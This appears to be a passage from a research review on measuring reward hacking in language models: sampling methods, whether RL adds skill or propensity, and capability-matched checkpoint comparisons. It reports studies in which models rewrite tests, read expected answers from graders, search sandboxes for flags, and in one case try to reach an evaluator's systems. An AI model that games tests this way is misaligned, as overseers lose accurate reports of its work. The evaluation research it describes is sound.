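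Both techniques can distort a comparison of exploit rates. The best wrappers often include knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating a bug and writing test cases. A wrapper that sends the model to read the test script helps it notice an exploit. Greedy decoding gives a single answer per task, so it will almost always miss an exploit that the model produces once in a thousand attempts. Repeated sampling with some randomness can find it.

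Better sampling methods are meant to improve each attempt. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) draws responses in proportion to the fourth power of the probability that the base model gives them, so a response twice as likely as another is drawn 16 times as often. Computing this for every possible response is infeasible, so the program repeatedly rewrites a draft from a random point and keeps or rejects the new version according to its probability. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

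Lowering the temperature, a common way to favour likely tokens, has a different effect from Karan and Du's method. Suppose a model starts 40 percent of its responses with A and always finishes them the same way. It starts the other 60 percent with B and then picks evenly among three endings. A low temperature favours B, the more likely start, while Karan and Du's method favours A, because the one complete response that starts with A is twice as likely as any that starts with B.

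Power sampling adds no new information to the model, but it favours typical text, and exploits may not be typical. If a particular exploit is a tenth as likely as a particular honest solution, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes it a ten-thousandth as likely. The method could therefore bring out a base model's ability to solve tasks honestly while hiding its exploits.

Light fine-tuning is the strongest remedy, because a small set of examples can teach a base model to follow instructions, call tools and stop when finished. It is also the most likely to add skill. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tried, and concluded that the training had passed on new ways of reasoning. An evaluator who fine-tunes an early checkpoint on a stronger model's solutions may also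 be teaching it new ways of reasoning. If a model deliberately withholds effort, any score these methods elicit is only a lower bound on its skill.

### How many samples are enough

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The earliest checkpoint in an EleutherAI experiment exploited its grader at a rate of 0.00029, or about once in 3,400 attempts. An evaluator who samples such a checkpoint 64 times has a 1.8 percent chance of seeing an exploit, and would need about 2,400 samples for a 50 percent chance.

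The same formula gives the chance of seeing no exploits in n runs as (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. Seeing no exploits in n runs therefore rules out only rates above about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. After 100 runs with no exploits, the true rate could still be 3 percent. Ruling out rates above 0.00029 would take more than 10,000 such runs.

Tasks differ in how exploitable they are, so pass@k has to be calculated for each task and then averaged. Suppose a model exploits half of the tasks in 20 percent of attempts and never exploits the other half. Its average rate is 10 percent, and applying the pass@k formula to that average gives a pass@50 of over 99 percent. The true figure is 50 percent, because more attempts don't help on the tasks it never exploits.

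The attempts must also be independent. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember earlier games. They often needed several games to discover a planted exploit, and after using it once, they almost always used it again. The ten games are therefore closer to one long attempt than to ten independent ones.

Even a perfect estimate of pass@k doesn't show whether an exploit is rare because the model lacks the skill or because it seldom tries it. To measure skill, the evaluator has to prompt the model to exploit the grader when drawing the samples.

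### Whether RL adds ability or reliability

Researchers have used pass@k mainly to find out whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do. The current debate began when Yue and colleagues compared RL-trained models with the models they were trained from. These starting models were base models for mathematics, and mostly instruction-tuned or similar models for coding and questions about images. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

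A wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number, so Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses could explain this result. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved on one benchmark. The base model had at least one sound attempt for 24 of its 25 problems. The researchers concluded that RL makes good solutions more frequent without creating new ones, and that it narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

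Karan and Du then showed that a base model could gain much of RL's benefit in a single answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6 percent with ordinary sampling, 74.8 percent with their sampling method and 78.5 percent after RL on mathematics. On HumanEval, the set of short programming problems, the base model scored 57.3 percent with their method, compared with 53.7 percent for the RL model, though the RL training had not included programming.

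Du and colleagues took 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong with greedy decoding both before and right after RL. They sampled the original model 64 times on each problem.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 problems solved before RL | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The model could already solve all 29, succeeding in nearly a quarter of single attempts. Du and colleagues also found that a further 2,000 steps of RL raised the lenient score from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. Better formatting can't explain that gain, so the longer training did improve the reasoning.

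Yang looked for problems that a starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, despite finishing each one, but that its RL version solved. After subtracting the reverse cases, these problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang checked 144 physics problems that seemed to show new ability in this way, and only five still did after more samples and closer reading.

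*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether RL only sharpens what the base model can already do, as these results might suggest. The test used 120 harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Karan and Du's method did not consistently improve on greedy decoding with Qwen3-4B-Base. The researchers then ran the base model alongside its RL-trained version. They used the RL model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed, and the base model wrote the rest.

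| Condition | Correct per attempt | Solved in at least one of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model, forced to write "Wait" at set points | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Base model with the RL model's choice at about 4% of tokens | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| RL model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

When the base model took about 4 percent of its tokens from the RL model, it recovered 90.5 percent of RL's gain. The RL model usually opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word recovered 35 percent of the gain. The RL model also often used words such as "Wait", but inserting them by a fixed rule hurt the base model's performance. The base model needed particular choices at particular points, and neither making likely text likelier nor copying the RL model's mannerisms was enough. With 256 attempts per problem,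 the base model solved 61.6 percent of problems and the RL model solved 61.4 percent, so these results are compatible with RL adding only reliability.

Other experiments do find that RL adds new ability. In *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a model to write formal specifications of programs, the RL model solved 33 problems within 256 attempts that the fine-tuned model it started from never solved. The fine-tuned model solved only one that the RL model didn't. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that choosing RL problems near the limit of a model's ability often improves results at both small and large numbers of attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while RL after SFT raised only pass@1. This last result is weaker evidence because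 it covers only 32 attempts, and in Yue and colleagues' comparisons the base model sometimes needed hundreds to catch up.

A controlled experiment largely reconciles these results. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The pretraining problems took between 2 and 10 operations. On problems of that length, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42 percent when the RL training problems took 11 to 14 operations, slightly too many for the base model to solve reliably.

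Whether RL carried a skill over to a new setting also depended on the pretraining data. The researchers put the same arithmetic into a new setting, much like moving a word problem from a zoo to a school. RL carried the skill over when the new setting made up 1 percent of the relevant pretraining data, but not when it made up 0.1 percent or none. They also found that adding a training stage between pretraining and RL, on problems like those in the RL stage, gave better results on the hardest problems than using the same amount of compute for RL alone. Such a stage may raise a model's skill before RL starts, so anyone who compares a checkpoint from before that stage with the RL-trained model would attribute the gain to RL.

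### From mathematics to exploits

These experiments concern mathematics, physics and coding, where the model is presumably trying to solve the problem every time, so they are less direct evidence about exploits.

When the exploit rate is measured per attempt, greater reliability counts as greater skill. Suppose RL raises a checkpoint's success rate at an exploit, when told to try, from 1 to 50 percent. Given 256 attempts, the early checkpoint would still succeed at least once 92 percent of the time, so by Yue and colleagues' standard RL added almost nothing. But the later checkpoint is 50 times as likely to succeed in a single attempt, so its exploit rate could rise 50-fold with no change in propensity. An early checkpoint's occasional success therefore doesn't rule out skill as the cause of the rise.

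Pretraining data also covers exploits much less evenly than it covers school mathematics. Hard-coding an answer is common in ordinary programming, so the data probably contains many examples of it. Code that searches a running grader for the expected result is rarer. If Zhang, Neubig and Yue's result holds for exploits, RL will mostly make common exploits more reliable, and it can add real ability for unusual ones only if the pretraining data included something similar.

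A model's starting exploit rate can be close to zero even when the exploit takes no skill. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied language-model judges that sometimes accept worthless answers to mathematics problems, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". Only 19 of 174,760 responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, or about one in 9,200, fell into any of 14 such patterns. The model can type a bracket, so the low rate has to come from it not noticing the exploit or not choosing it.

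Lyu and colleagues also found that these small starting rates matter during RL. They fine-tuned the model so that each pattern appeared at a different rate, then trained it by RL against the judges. In all 12 main runs where an exploit took over, the first to do so had the highest product of its pre-RL frequency and the judge's acceptance rate for it.

However, the early exploit rate alone does not reliably predict the later one. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 RL runs on programming problems with a loophole. Models with a higher starting exploit rate sometimes took longer to reach a rate of 50%. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem all changed the timing, which also varied between runs with identical settings. Two early checkpoints with the same elicited skill and propensity could therefore end up with very different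 exploit rates.

### Estimating rare exploits by reasoning interpolation

Direct sampling takes thousands of attempts to find a rare exploit, so EleutherAI tried a shortcut in 2026 with djinn, its collection of exploitable coding problems. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B on one set of exploit types, saved checkpoints, and tested them on ten other types. They then tried to estimate how often each checkpoint would exploit the grader without prompting.

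Reasoning interpolation used a second copy of the model, the donor, fine-tuned on problems paired with exploits, with no reasoning in between. When allowed to reason before answering, the donor still produced working exploits about 34 percent of the time, and its reasoning usually showed that it meant to. The checkpoint then received the first few words of this reasoning as the start of its own and continued from there.

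The checkpoint exploits more often with such a start, so the researchers had to correct for the help. They used importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the frequency of a rare event by making it common and then weighting each case by how unlikely it would normally be. For one problem, the estimate is

estimated exploit rate = (1/m) × Σ E(i) × p(i)/q(i)

Here m is the number of attempts, and E(i) is 1 if attempt i is an exploit and 0 if not. The checkpoint would write the opening words of attempt i with probability p(i), and the donor would write them with probability q(i). If the donor writes a certain opening once in 10 responses and the checkpoint would write it once in 10,000, each exploit that follows it counts as a thousandth of an exploit. The researchers then averaged the estimates over all the problems.

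To check the estimates, they measured the true rates by brute force, with 64 attempts per problem at the first five checkpoints below and three attempts per problem at the rest.

| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate | Estimated divided by measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 | 0.017* |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 | 0.000011 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 | 0.028* |
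| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.18 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 2.5 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.7 |

*Calculated from the two rates in the row. EleutherAI's published table gives 0.0017 and 0.0029, about ten times too low.

The early estimates were far too low, in the worst cases by a factor of about 100,000. The late ones were too high, and some exceeded 1, which is impossible for a rate. The formula is right on average if the donor can write any opening the checkpoint can, but the donor rarely wrote the openings that most often led this checkpoint to an exploit, so the estimate missed most of the probability. The measured rate at the first checkpoint is uncertain because it rests on only two exploits, but that can't explain an error this large.

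Four of the ten exploit types never appeared before checkpoint 25. They were generally the more complicated ones, such as reading the expected answer from the grader's local variables or installing a hook that watches those variables while the program runs. With 64 attempts at each of the 62 problems they covered, each earlier checkpoint had 3,968 runs without an exploit. By the 3/n rule, the average rate could have been as high as 0.00076, and the rate on any single problem nearly 5 percent. For these four types, the estimate at checkpoint 25 was 0.00081, close to the measured rate of 0.00099. Earlier estimates were erratic, falling from 0.000074 at checkpoint 6 to 0.00000009 at checkpoint 15 even though training was pushing the model towards exploits.

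The method fails mainly because of the way early exploits happen. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind the measured exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

| Checkpoint | Exploits examined | Share with no such word |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% |

Most early exploits contained no exploit-related reasoning. The model seemed to be working honestly and happened to write code that the grader wrongly accepted. The donor's openings lead the checkpoint towards deliberate exploits, so they don't elicit these accidental ones. A word search can miss a plan described in other terms, and four exploits is a very small sample, but the change by checkpoint 44 is large.

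If most of an early checkpoint's exploits are accidental and most of a later one's are deliberate, the ratio of their rates understates the rise in deliberate exploitation. Extra sampling doesn't help, because it collects more accidental exploits. The evaluator has to read the successful runs or restrict the test to exploits that are hard to produce by mistake. EleutherAI restricted its main analyses this way, leaving out hard-coding and stalling the grader because poor code often does both unintentionally.

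Reasoning interpolation was more useful for bringing out exploits than for estimating how often they occur. The first checkpoint exploited its grader in about 0.03 percent of ordinary attempts, but in 4.1 percent when it started from five words of the donor's reasoning and in 18.6 percent when it started from 100 words. Openings of the same lengths written by Claude led to exploits in less than 1 percent of attempts. The checkpoint could evidently complete many exploits that it almost never began on its own. But the donor had trained on exploits of the same problems used in the test, so its openings may have given the checkpoint the idea for an exploit as well as the inclination to try one. The problem descriptions also contained hints.

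The trend in the estimates also predicted which exploit types would become common, with a perfect score by the second cutoff. EleutherAI acknowledges that this was an easy test, because most of the cases that stayed rare came from control models that had never been trained on exploits.

All these checkpoints came from supervised fine-tuning on exploits, not from RL. EleutherAI chose fine-tuning because it was cheaper and more predictable than RL, which also had technical problems. Fine-tuning trains the model on complete exploits, whereas RL can only strengthen exploits the model produces itself. The order in which exploit types appear, and the shift from accidental to deliberate ones, may therefore differ under RL.

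### When elicitation creates the propensity

EleutherAI's experiment also illustrates the main objection to using fine-tuning for elicitation. After training on one set of exploit types, the model's rate of using other types without being asked rose from about 0.03 to 61 percent. Fine-tuning an early checkpoint on exploits may therefore create the propensity that the comparison was meant to control for. If that checkpoint then exploits its grader as often as the later one, the evaluator might wrongly conclude that RL changed only the model's skill.

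Lyu and colleagues' results make this objection hard to dismiss, because the exploits they studied took no skill. They mixed each worthless answer into the fine-tuning data at 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent. The model then produced these answers more often, and higher percentages led to higher rates. Under RL, exploits took over in 12 of the 33 main runs that started from these models and in none of the three that started from a model not trained on the worthless answers. Khalifa and colleagues also found that about 1 percent of cheating examples in the fine-tuning data was enough for exploits to take hold under RL. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work in which training on low-stakes exploits led to new kinds of exploit in new environments.

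One way to address this confound is to fine-tune the base model on unrelated tasks. Ordinary programming examples can teach it to follow instructions, use tools and stop, without showing it an exploit. The control model that EleutherAI trained on ordinary data never exploited its grader in more than 10 percent of attempts. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that after ordinary coding RL, two models cheated on impossible programming problems in 0.5 and 6.4 percent of attempts, compared with 52 and 13 percent after RL on tasks deliberately open to exploits. But on a different test of reward hacking, one model's rate rose from 23 to 30 percent after the ordinary training. Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks also gives the model no practice at exploits, so its score may still understate its skill.

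Another reply is to train on some exploit types and test on others, so that the model can't simply repeat a technique it has just learned. A general readiness to exploit can still spread to the held-out types, as seems to have happened with GPT-OSS. Held-out types are therefore better suited to measuring skill, with prompts that ask for exploits, than to measuring propensity. The evaluator can measure skill on the fine-tuned copy and propensity on the original checkpoint.

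The evaluator can also give both checkpoints the same fine-tuning examples, number of training steps, wrapper and number of attempts. If the fine-tuning adds the same amount of skill to each, the difference between them stays the same. But a checkpoint that is already good at exploits has less to gain, so it may improve less. Suppose an early and a late checkpoint exploit their grader in 5 and 60 percent of attempts when asked, and in 70 and 75 percent after the same fine-tuning. The early checkpoint may have already had the skill and needed help to show it, or it may have learned the skill from the examples.

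Repeating the fine-tuning with different numbers of examples can help show whether it draws out a skill the early checkpoint already had or teaches a new one. If ten examples are enough to bring the checkpoint to 70 percent, including on exploit types not in the examples, it probably had most of the skill already. If the checkpoint needs thousands of examples and improves gradually, the fine-tuning is probably teaching the skill, and the original 5 percent is closer to the checkpoint's real skill before RL.

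## Comparing checkpoints at equal capability

Fine-tuning an early checkpoint to bring out its skill changes the model being studied, whereas capability matching changes only the comparison. To match capability, the evaluator can count failed exploits as well as successful ones, choose exploits that every checkpoint can carry out, keep only the tasks that both checkpoints can exploit when asked, or adjust for skill with a regression.

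### Counting attempts as well as successes

To count attempts, an evaluator decides in advance which actions count as trying an exploit. The evaluator then reads every run, including those that failed the grader, and records separately whether the model tried an exploit and whether it succeeded. Comparing attempt rates controls for differences in how well models carry out exploits, but not in how well they notice them.

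Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, recorded both. They gave 22 models 23 challenges from Cybench, a set of security exercises in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden string, called a flag. The models had 30 minutes per challenge and could search the web. A run counted as cheating if the model looked for a published solution or searched its own sandbox, the isolated computer it was working on, for the flag. A language model judged every transcript, a program searched for suspicious commands, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. With no instruction about cheating, four of the models gave these results:

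| Model | Challenges with a cheating attempt | Passed with cheating | Passed without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 of 23 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 12 of 23 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 of 23 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 of 23 | 8 | 2 |

GPT-5.4 succeeded at cheating eight times as often as Haiku, but the two tried almost equally often.

The same is true across all 22 models. The researchers repeated the challenges with a prompt that threatened automatic failure for cheating, and the number a model solved honestly under that threat is a reasonable measure of its skill. The correlations calculated from the published results are 0.61 between this number and successful cheating under the ordinary prompt, but only 0.20 between this number and attempted cheating. With so few models, 0.20 is not distinguishable from zero. Stronger models may mostly be better at cheating rather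 than more inclined to cheat, and counting only successes would not show the difference.

Part of the difference between the two correlations may come from how attempts were labeled. A strong model that searches for a published solution, finds nothing useful and then solves the challenge properly still counts as passing with cheating. Some attempts are also easy to excuse, because the ordinary prompt didn't forbid searching for solutions and the researchers had supplied the search tool. Models tried to cheat on 33.0 percent of challenges under the ordinary prompt, 18.6 percent when told to solve them legitimately, and 8.5 percent when threatened with failure.

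Attempts can also come long before successes during RL. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained on medium and hard programming problems. They earned half a point if their code compiled and three more if it passed every test. They could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, though the prompt never suggested it. Both models went through three phases, in all five repetitions of the experiment:

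| Phase | Training steps | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Failed exploits | 0 to about 10 | Often rewrote the test function, but with checks that their own solutions failed |
| Retreat | about 10 to 25 | Mostly tried to solve the problems and rarely succeeded |
| Rebound | from about 25 | Replaced the checks with print statements, so that any solution passed |

The models were rewriting tests from the first step, so judging by attempts, RL mainly taught them a way of doing it that worked. Counting only successes would make exploiting look almost absent at first and dominant later, as if RL had created the tendency.

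But the early rewrites may not have been attempts to cheat. A model trying to cheat would have little reason to write checks that its own code fails. Programmers often put tests next to their code, and a model that had learned to do this would have produced the same record. In that case, the tendency to exploit did arise during RL, when the models replaced real checks with empty ones. An evaluator who counts attempts therefore has to look at what each attempt could have achieved, as well as which file the model changed.

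The attempt rate also depends on whether earlier attempts were rewarded and on how many problems the model can solve honestly. During the retreat, the models rewrote the tests less often because doing so had earned no reward. Comparing checkpoints from steps 20 and 100 would therefore show a larger rise in attempts than comparing those from steps 0 and 100. On easier problems, Phi solved enough to keep working honestly and never returned to exploiting, but Llama solved fewer and did return. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update, both models returned to exploiting sooner when the limit was lower.

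### Exploits that every checkpoint can carry out

Evaluators can also choose exploits so easy that skill hardly matters. They ask every checkpoint to carry out each candidate exploit, keep those that every checkpoint nearly always completes, and then compare how often each checkpoint uses them unasked. For the same reason, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues included settings where the exploit takes little skill, such as choosing an answer described in the prompt as high-scoring.

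*School of Reward Hacks*, a set of 1,073 short tasks, is another example. Each prompt states a flawed method for grading the answer. One asks for a guide to fixing phone batteries, to be rated on the number of solutions it offers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B claimed to offer 66 separate fixes but listed "Turn off battery-heavy widgets" as both number 37 and number 40, a repetition that any model able to write a list could produce.

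*It's Just a Small Weapon* used these tasks to compare GPT-OSS 20B with copies trained to follow a written constitution, whose rules included never gaming an evaluation. The copies exploited the stated grading less often than the original. Their scores stayed close to the original's on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, and IFBench, a test of instruction-following. Since the exploits take almost no skill and general ability hardly changed, the training probably made the copies less inclined to exploit the grading.

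But on a much harder test, in which models repair faults in real software and the tests contradict the task, the copies exploited about as often as the original, so their reluctance to pad lists evidently didn't extend to cheating on software tests. Easy exploits measure propensity most clearly, but the results may not apply to harder ones. Testing only easy exploits also leaves out the ones that prompted the concern, such as reading the expected answer from a running grader.

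Choosing easy exploits can also create a false gap between checkpoints if the evaluator keeps adjusting the tasks until the late checkpoint exploits them. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) calls this circular analysis. Suppose both checkpoints exploit the grader in 10 percent of runs in each of 100 scenarios, and the evaluator runs the late checkpoint ten times in each. About seven scenarios will show three or more exploits by luck. If the evaluator keeps those seven and counts the same runs, the late checkpoint will appear to exploit the grader at least 30 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the early one. Fresh runs of both checkpoints on the chosen scenarios would remove the false gap.

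Järviniemi and colleagues' first test scenarios produced almost no misbehaviour, so they revised the scenarios to produce more. They tried the changes on randomly chosen models and randomly chosen versions of each scenario to avoid tuning the test to one model.

### Tasks that both checkpoints can exploit when asked

An evaluator can also keep harder exploits and drop only the tasks that one of the checkpoints can't exploit. The evaluator first runs each checkpoint several times on every task, with instructions to exploit it. The evaluator then keeps the tasks that both managed to exploit, runs both checkpoints on those tasks with an ordinary prompt, and compares how often each exploits them without being asked.

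In the invented example below, each checkpoint makes one unasked attempt at each of 200 tasks.

| Tasks | Number | Exploits by the early checkpoint | Exploits by the late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed when asked | 40 | 10 (25%) | 14 (35%) |
| Only the late checkpoint succeeds when asked | 120 | 0 | 50 (42%) |
| Neither succeeds when asked | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 200 | 10 (5%) | 64 (32%) |

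Across all tasks, the late checkpoint exploits more than six times as often as the early one, a gap of 27 percentage points. On the 40 tasks that both can exploit, it exploits only 1.4 times as often, a gap of 10 points. Most of the raw gap came from tasks that the early checkpoint could not have exploited. Using the same 40 tasks for both checkpoints avoids the error of comparing each on its own selection of runs.

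Even the remaining 10 points may be due to skill. A task qualifies if the early checkpoint exploited it when asked, but the checkpoint may have succeeded only once in several attempts. If it can exploit 26 of the 40 tasks reliably and the other 14 in one attempt out of five, it would succeed on about 29 when asked to exploit each task once. If it then chose to exploit 35 percent of the time, as often as the late checkpoint, it would produce about 10 exploits, which is the number in the table. Requiring both checkpoints to succeed in, say, nine of ten attempts when asked would largely remove this bias but leave fewer tasks.

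The retained tasks may also be unusual for the weaker checkpoint. They are the only ones it can exploit, perhaps because its training data contained examples of those exploits. If the examples presented the exploits as normal practice, the checkpoint may use them more readily than unfamiliar ones. An evaluator could test this by giving it a working exploit for each of the other 120 tasks. If it used only 10 percent of these exploits, the gap between the checkpoints on those tasks would be 32 points, and the matched tasks would have greatly understated the change in propensity.

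The two biases work in opposite directions, so the true difference could be larger or smaller than a matched gap of 10 points. The gap measures only how the checkpoints behave on 40 fairly easy exploits. If RL made the model more inclined to use difficult exploits in particular, this comparison can't detect it.

### Adjusting by regression

Regression keeps all the tasks and estimates how much of the gap remains after allowing for skill. A common choice is logistic regression, which works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

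ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + d × L + s × Z

Here p is the probability that a run contains an exploit, L is 1 for the late checkpoint and 0 for the early one, and Z is a capability score. The coefficients b, d and s are the values that best fit the runs. The odds ratio of an exploit for the late checkpoint relative to the early one, at the same capability, is e^d, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

In the example, the early checkpoint exploits the grader in 10 of its 200 runs and the late one in 64 of 200, so the raw odds ratio is 8.9. If Z records whether the checkpoint could exploit that task when asked, the regression gives a ratio of 2.0. This is still higher than the 1.6 on the 40 matched tasks, because the regression compares the early checkpoint's 40 exploitable tasks with all 160 of the late one's. The late checkpoint exploits the extra 120 tasks more often than the matched 40, and the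 regression counts that as a difference between checkpoints, although it may be a difference between tasks.

Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds to percentage points because a rise from 1 to 5 percent is a much bigger change than a rise from 50 to 54. This is sensible for rare behaviour, but the exploit rate is skill multiplied by choice, and doubling a rate roughly doubles its odds only when the rate is low. A rise from 1 to 2 percent roughly doubles the odds, while a rise from 40 to 80 percent multiplies them by six. A regression on the logarithm of the rate is therefore better for common exploits.

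The score also needs to vary within each checkpoint. With only two checkpoints and one overall benchmark score for each, the later checkpoint always has the higher score, so no calculation can separate the effect of the score from the effect of being the later checkpoint. The evaluator can solve this by using asked rates for individual tasks or many checkpoints whose scores overlap. Adjusting for a noisy measure of skill removes only part of the effect of skill, and the rest looks like propensity. Skill is also a result of training, so adjusting for it can introduce the kind of bias that Montgomery and colleagues demonstrated.

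### Which capability to match on

All of these methods need a measure of capability, and a general benchmark score is often the easiest to obtain. But it may be a poor measure of a model's ability to find exploits, since success at Thaman's or Mouzouni's tasks did not establish that a model could find the exploits in them.

The score should also come from a test in which the model can't cheat or has a strong reason not to. With no instruction about cheating, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each solved two of the Cybench challenges honestly, which made them look equally capable. When told to solve the challenges legitimately, GPT-5.4 solved nine and Haiku still solved two. GPT-5.4's honest score was low in the first case because it cheated instead. *From Rebound to Remedy* avoids this problem by measuring exploits when the model has access to the test function and honest ability when it doesn't.

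Skill at exploiting graders raises the exploit rate, while skill at solving tasks honestly lowers it. An evaluator should therefore match checkpoints on both how often they exploit the grader when asked to and how often they solve the tasks honestly, if enough tasks remain after matching.

The results of Kouremetis and colleagues allow a rough match on honest skill alone:

| Model | Solved honestly under threat of failure | Tried to cheat when given no instruction |
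|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16 of 23 | 5 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 of 23 | 10 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

Opus 4.8 tried to cheat three times as often as GPT-5.5, although the two could solve similar numbers of challenges. When told to solve the challenges legitimately, Opus 4.8 solved 20 without cheating, which must include at least 12 of the 15 on which it had previously tried to cheat. Typing a search query takes little skill, so the difference probably reflects each model's propensity to cheat or what it assumed was allowed. The models come from different developers and differ in much more than RL, so this comparison can't show what caused the difference.

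### Whether more capable models cheat more

If skill were the main cause of exploiting, exploit rates should rise with capability across many models. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that they do. The researchers changed the tests in programming problems from LiveCodeBench and repair tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in large software projects, to contradict the written task. Some tasks had one wrong answer in the tests, and others had two tests that could not both pass. The prompt told the model to stop and report any faulty test, so a model could pass only by disobeying.

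Among the eight models tested, the more capable ones generally cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5, the strongest, passed 76 percent of the tasks with one wrong answer and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7, so a newer model can be both more skilled and less inclined to cheat.

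Zhong and colleagues also found that models of similar ability cheat in different ways. On the tasks with contradictory tests, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder used test editing for more than 79 percent of their exploits. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote special cases, redefined what "equal" meant, and wrote functions that gave different answers on successive calls, and these other methods made up more than 42 percent of their exploits. An evaluator who counted only test editing, because every model can do it, would underestimate how often the OpenAI models cheated.

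How two models compare also depends on the prompt. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85 percent of the time when the prompt gave loose guidance. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5 cheated 1 percent of the time and o3 33 percent. The choice of prompt did not significantly affect scores on the original problems. Two equally capable models could therefore cheat at similar rates under one prompt and very different rates under another, so a matched comparison needs several prompts.

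The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear trend between capability and cheating in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a survey published in July 2026. AISI used a language model to look for cheating attempts in its own hacking tests, and its figures are minimums because this monitor missed some cases. All five models cheated, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). AISI concludes that, alongside raw capability, the details of a model's training substantially affect cheating, including training meant to make the model behave well.

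That conclusion is plausible, but five models are too few to rule out a trend. A rank correlation across five models is significant at the 5 percent level only if the models fall in exactly the same order on both measures. Also, Zhong and colleagues counted successful exploits, which require skill, while AISI counted attempts. In the Cybench results, successes rose with skill but attempts barely did, so both studies could be right.

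Counting attempts also captured AISI's most alarming case. A set-up error had made one task impossible, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt failed, so a count of successful exploits would have missed it.

Järviniemi and colleagues studied misbehaviour by 23 models in more than 600,000 runs. They varied 12 features of each scenario, such as whether the model's goal conflicted with what people wanted, and used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed the odds of misbehaviour. They gave each combination of model and scenario its own baseline, so that a model's general tendency to misbehave did not distort the estimates. When they sorted the models into four groups by capability, the clearest trend was that goal conflicts had a larger effect on more capable models, though individual models varied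 a good deal.

The misbehaviour in this study was mostly hiding a message, misreporting a security alert or similar acts, not exploiting a grader, but its caution about capability trends applies equally to exploits. The researchers are more confident in their estimates for individual models than in the trends with capability, which they consider much harder to establish. More capable models usually come from later training runs with different data and different safety training, and five or six models are too few to separate these influences.

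The newest results make a simple upward trend even less likely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, reports how often 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. The seven best-ranked models were all from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

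| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
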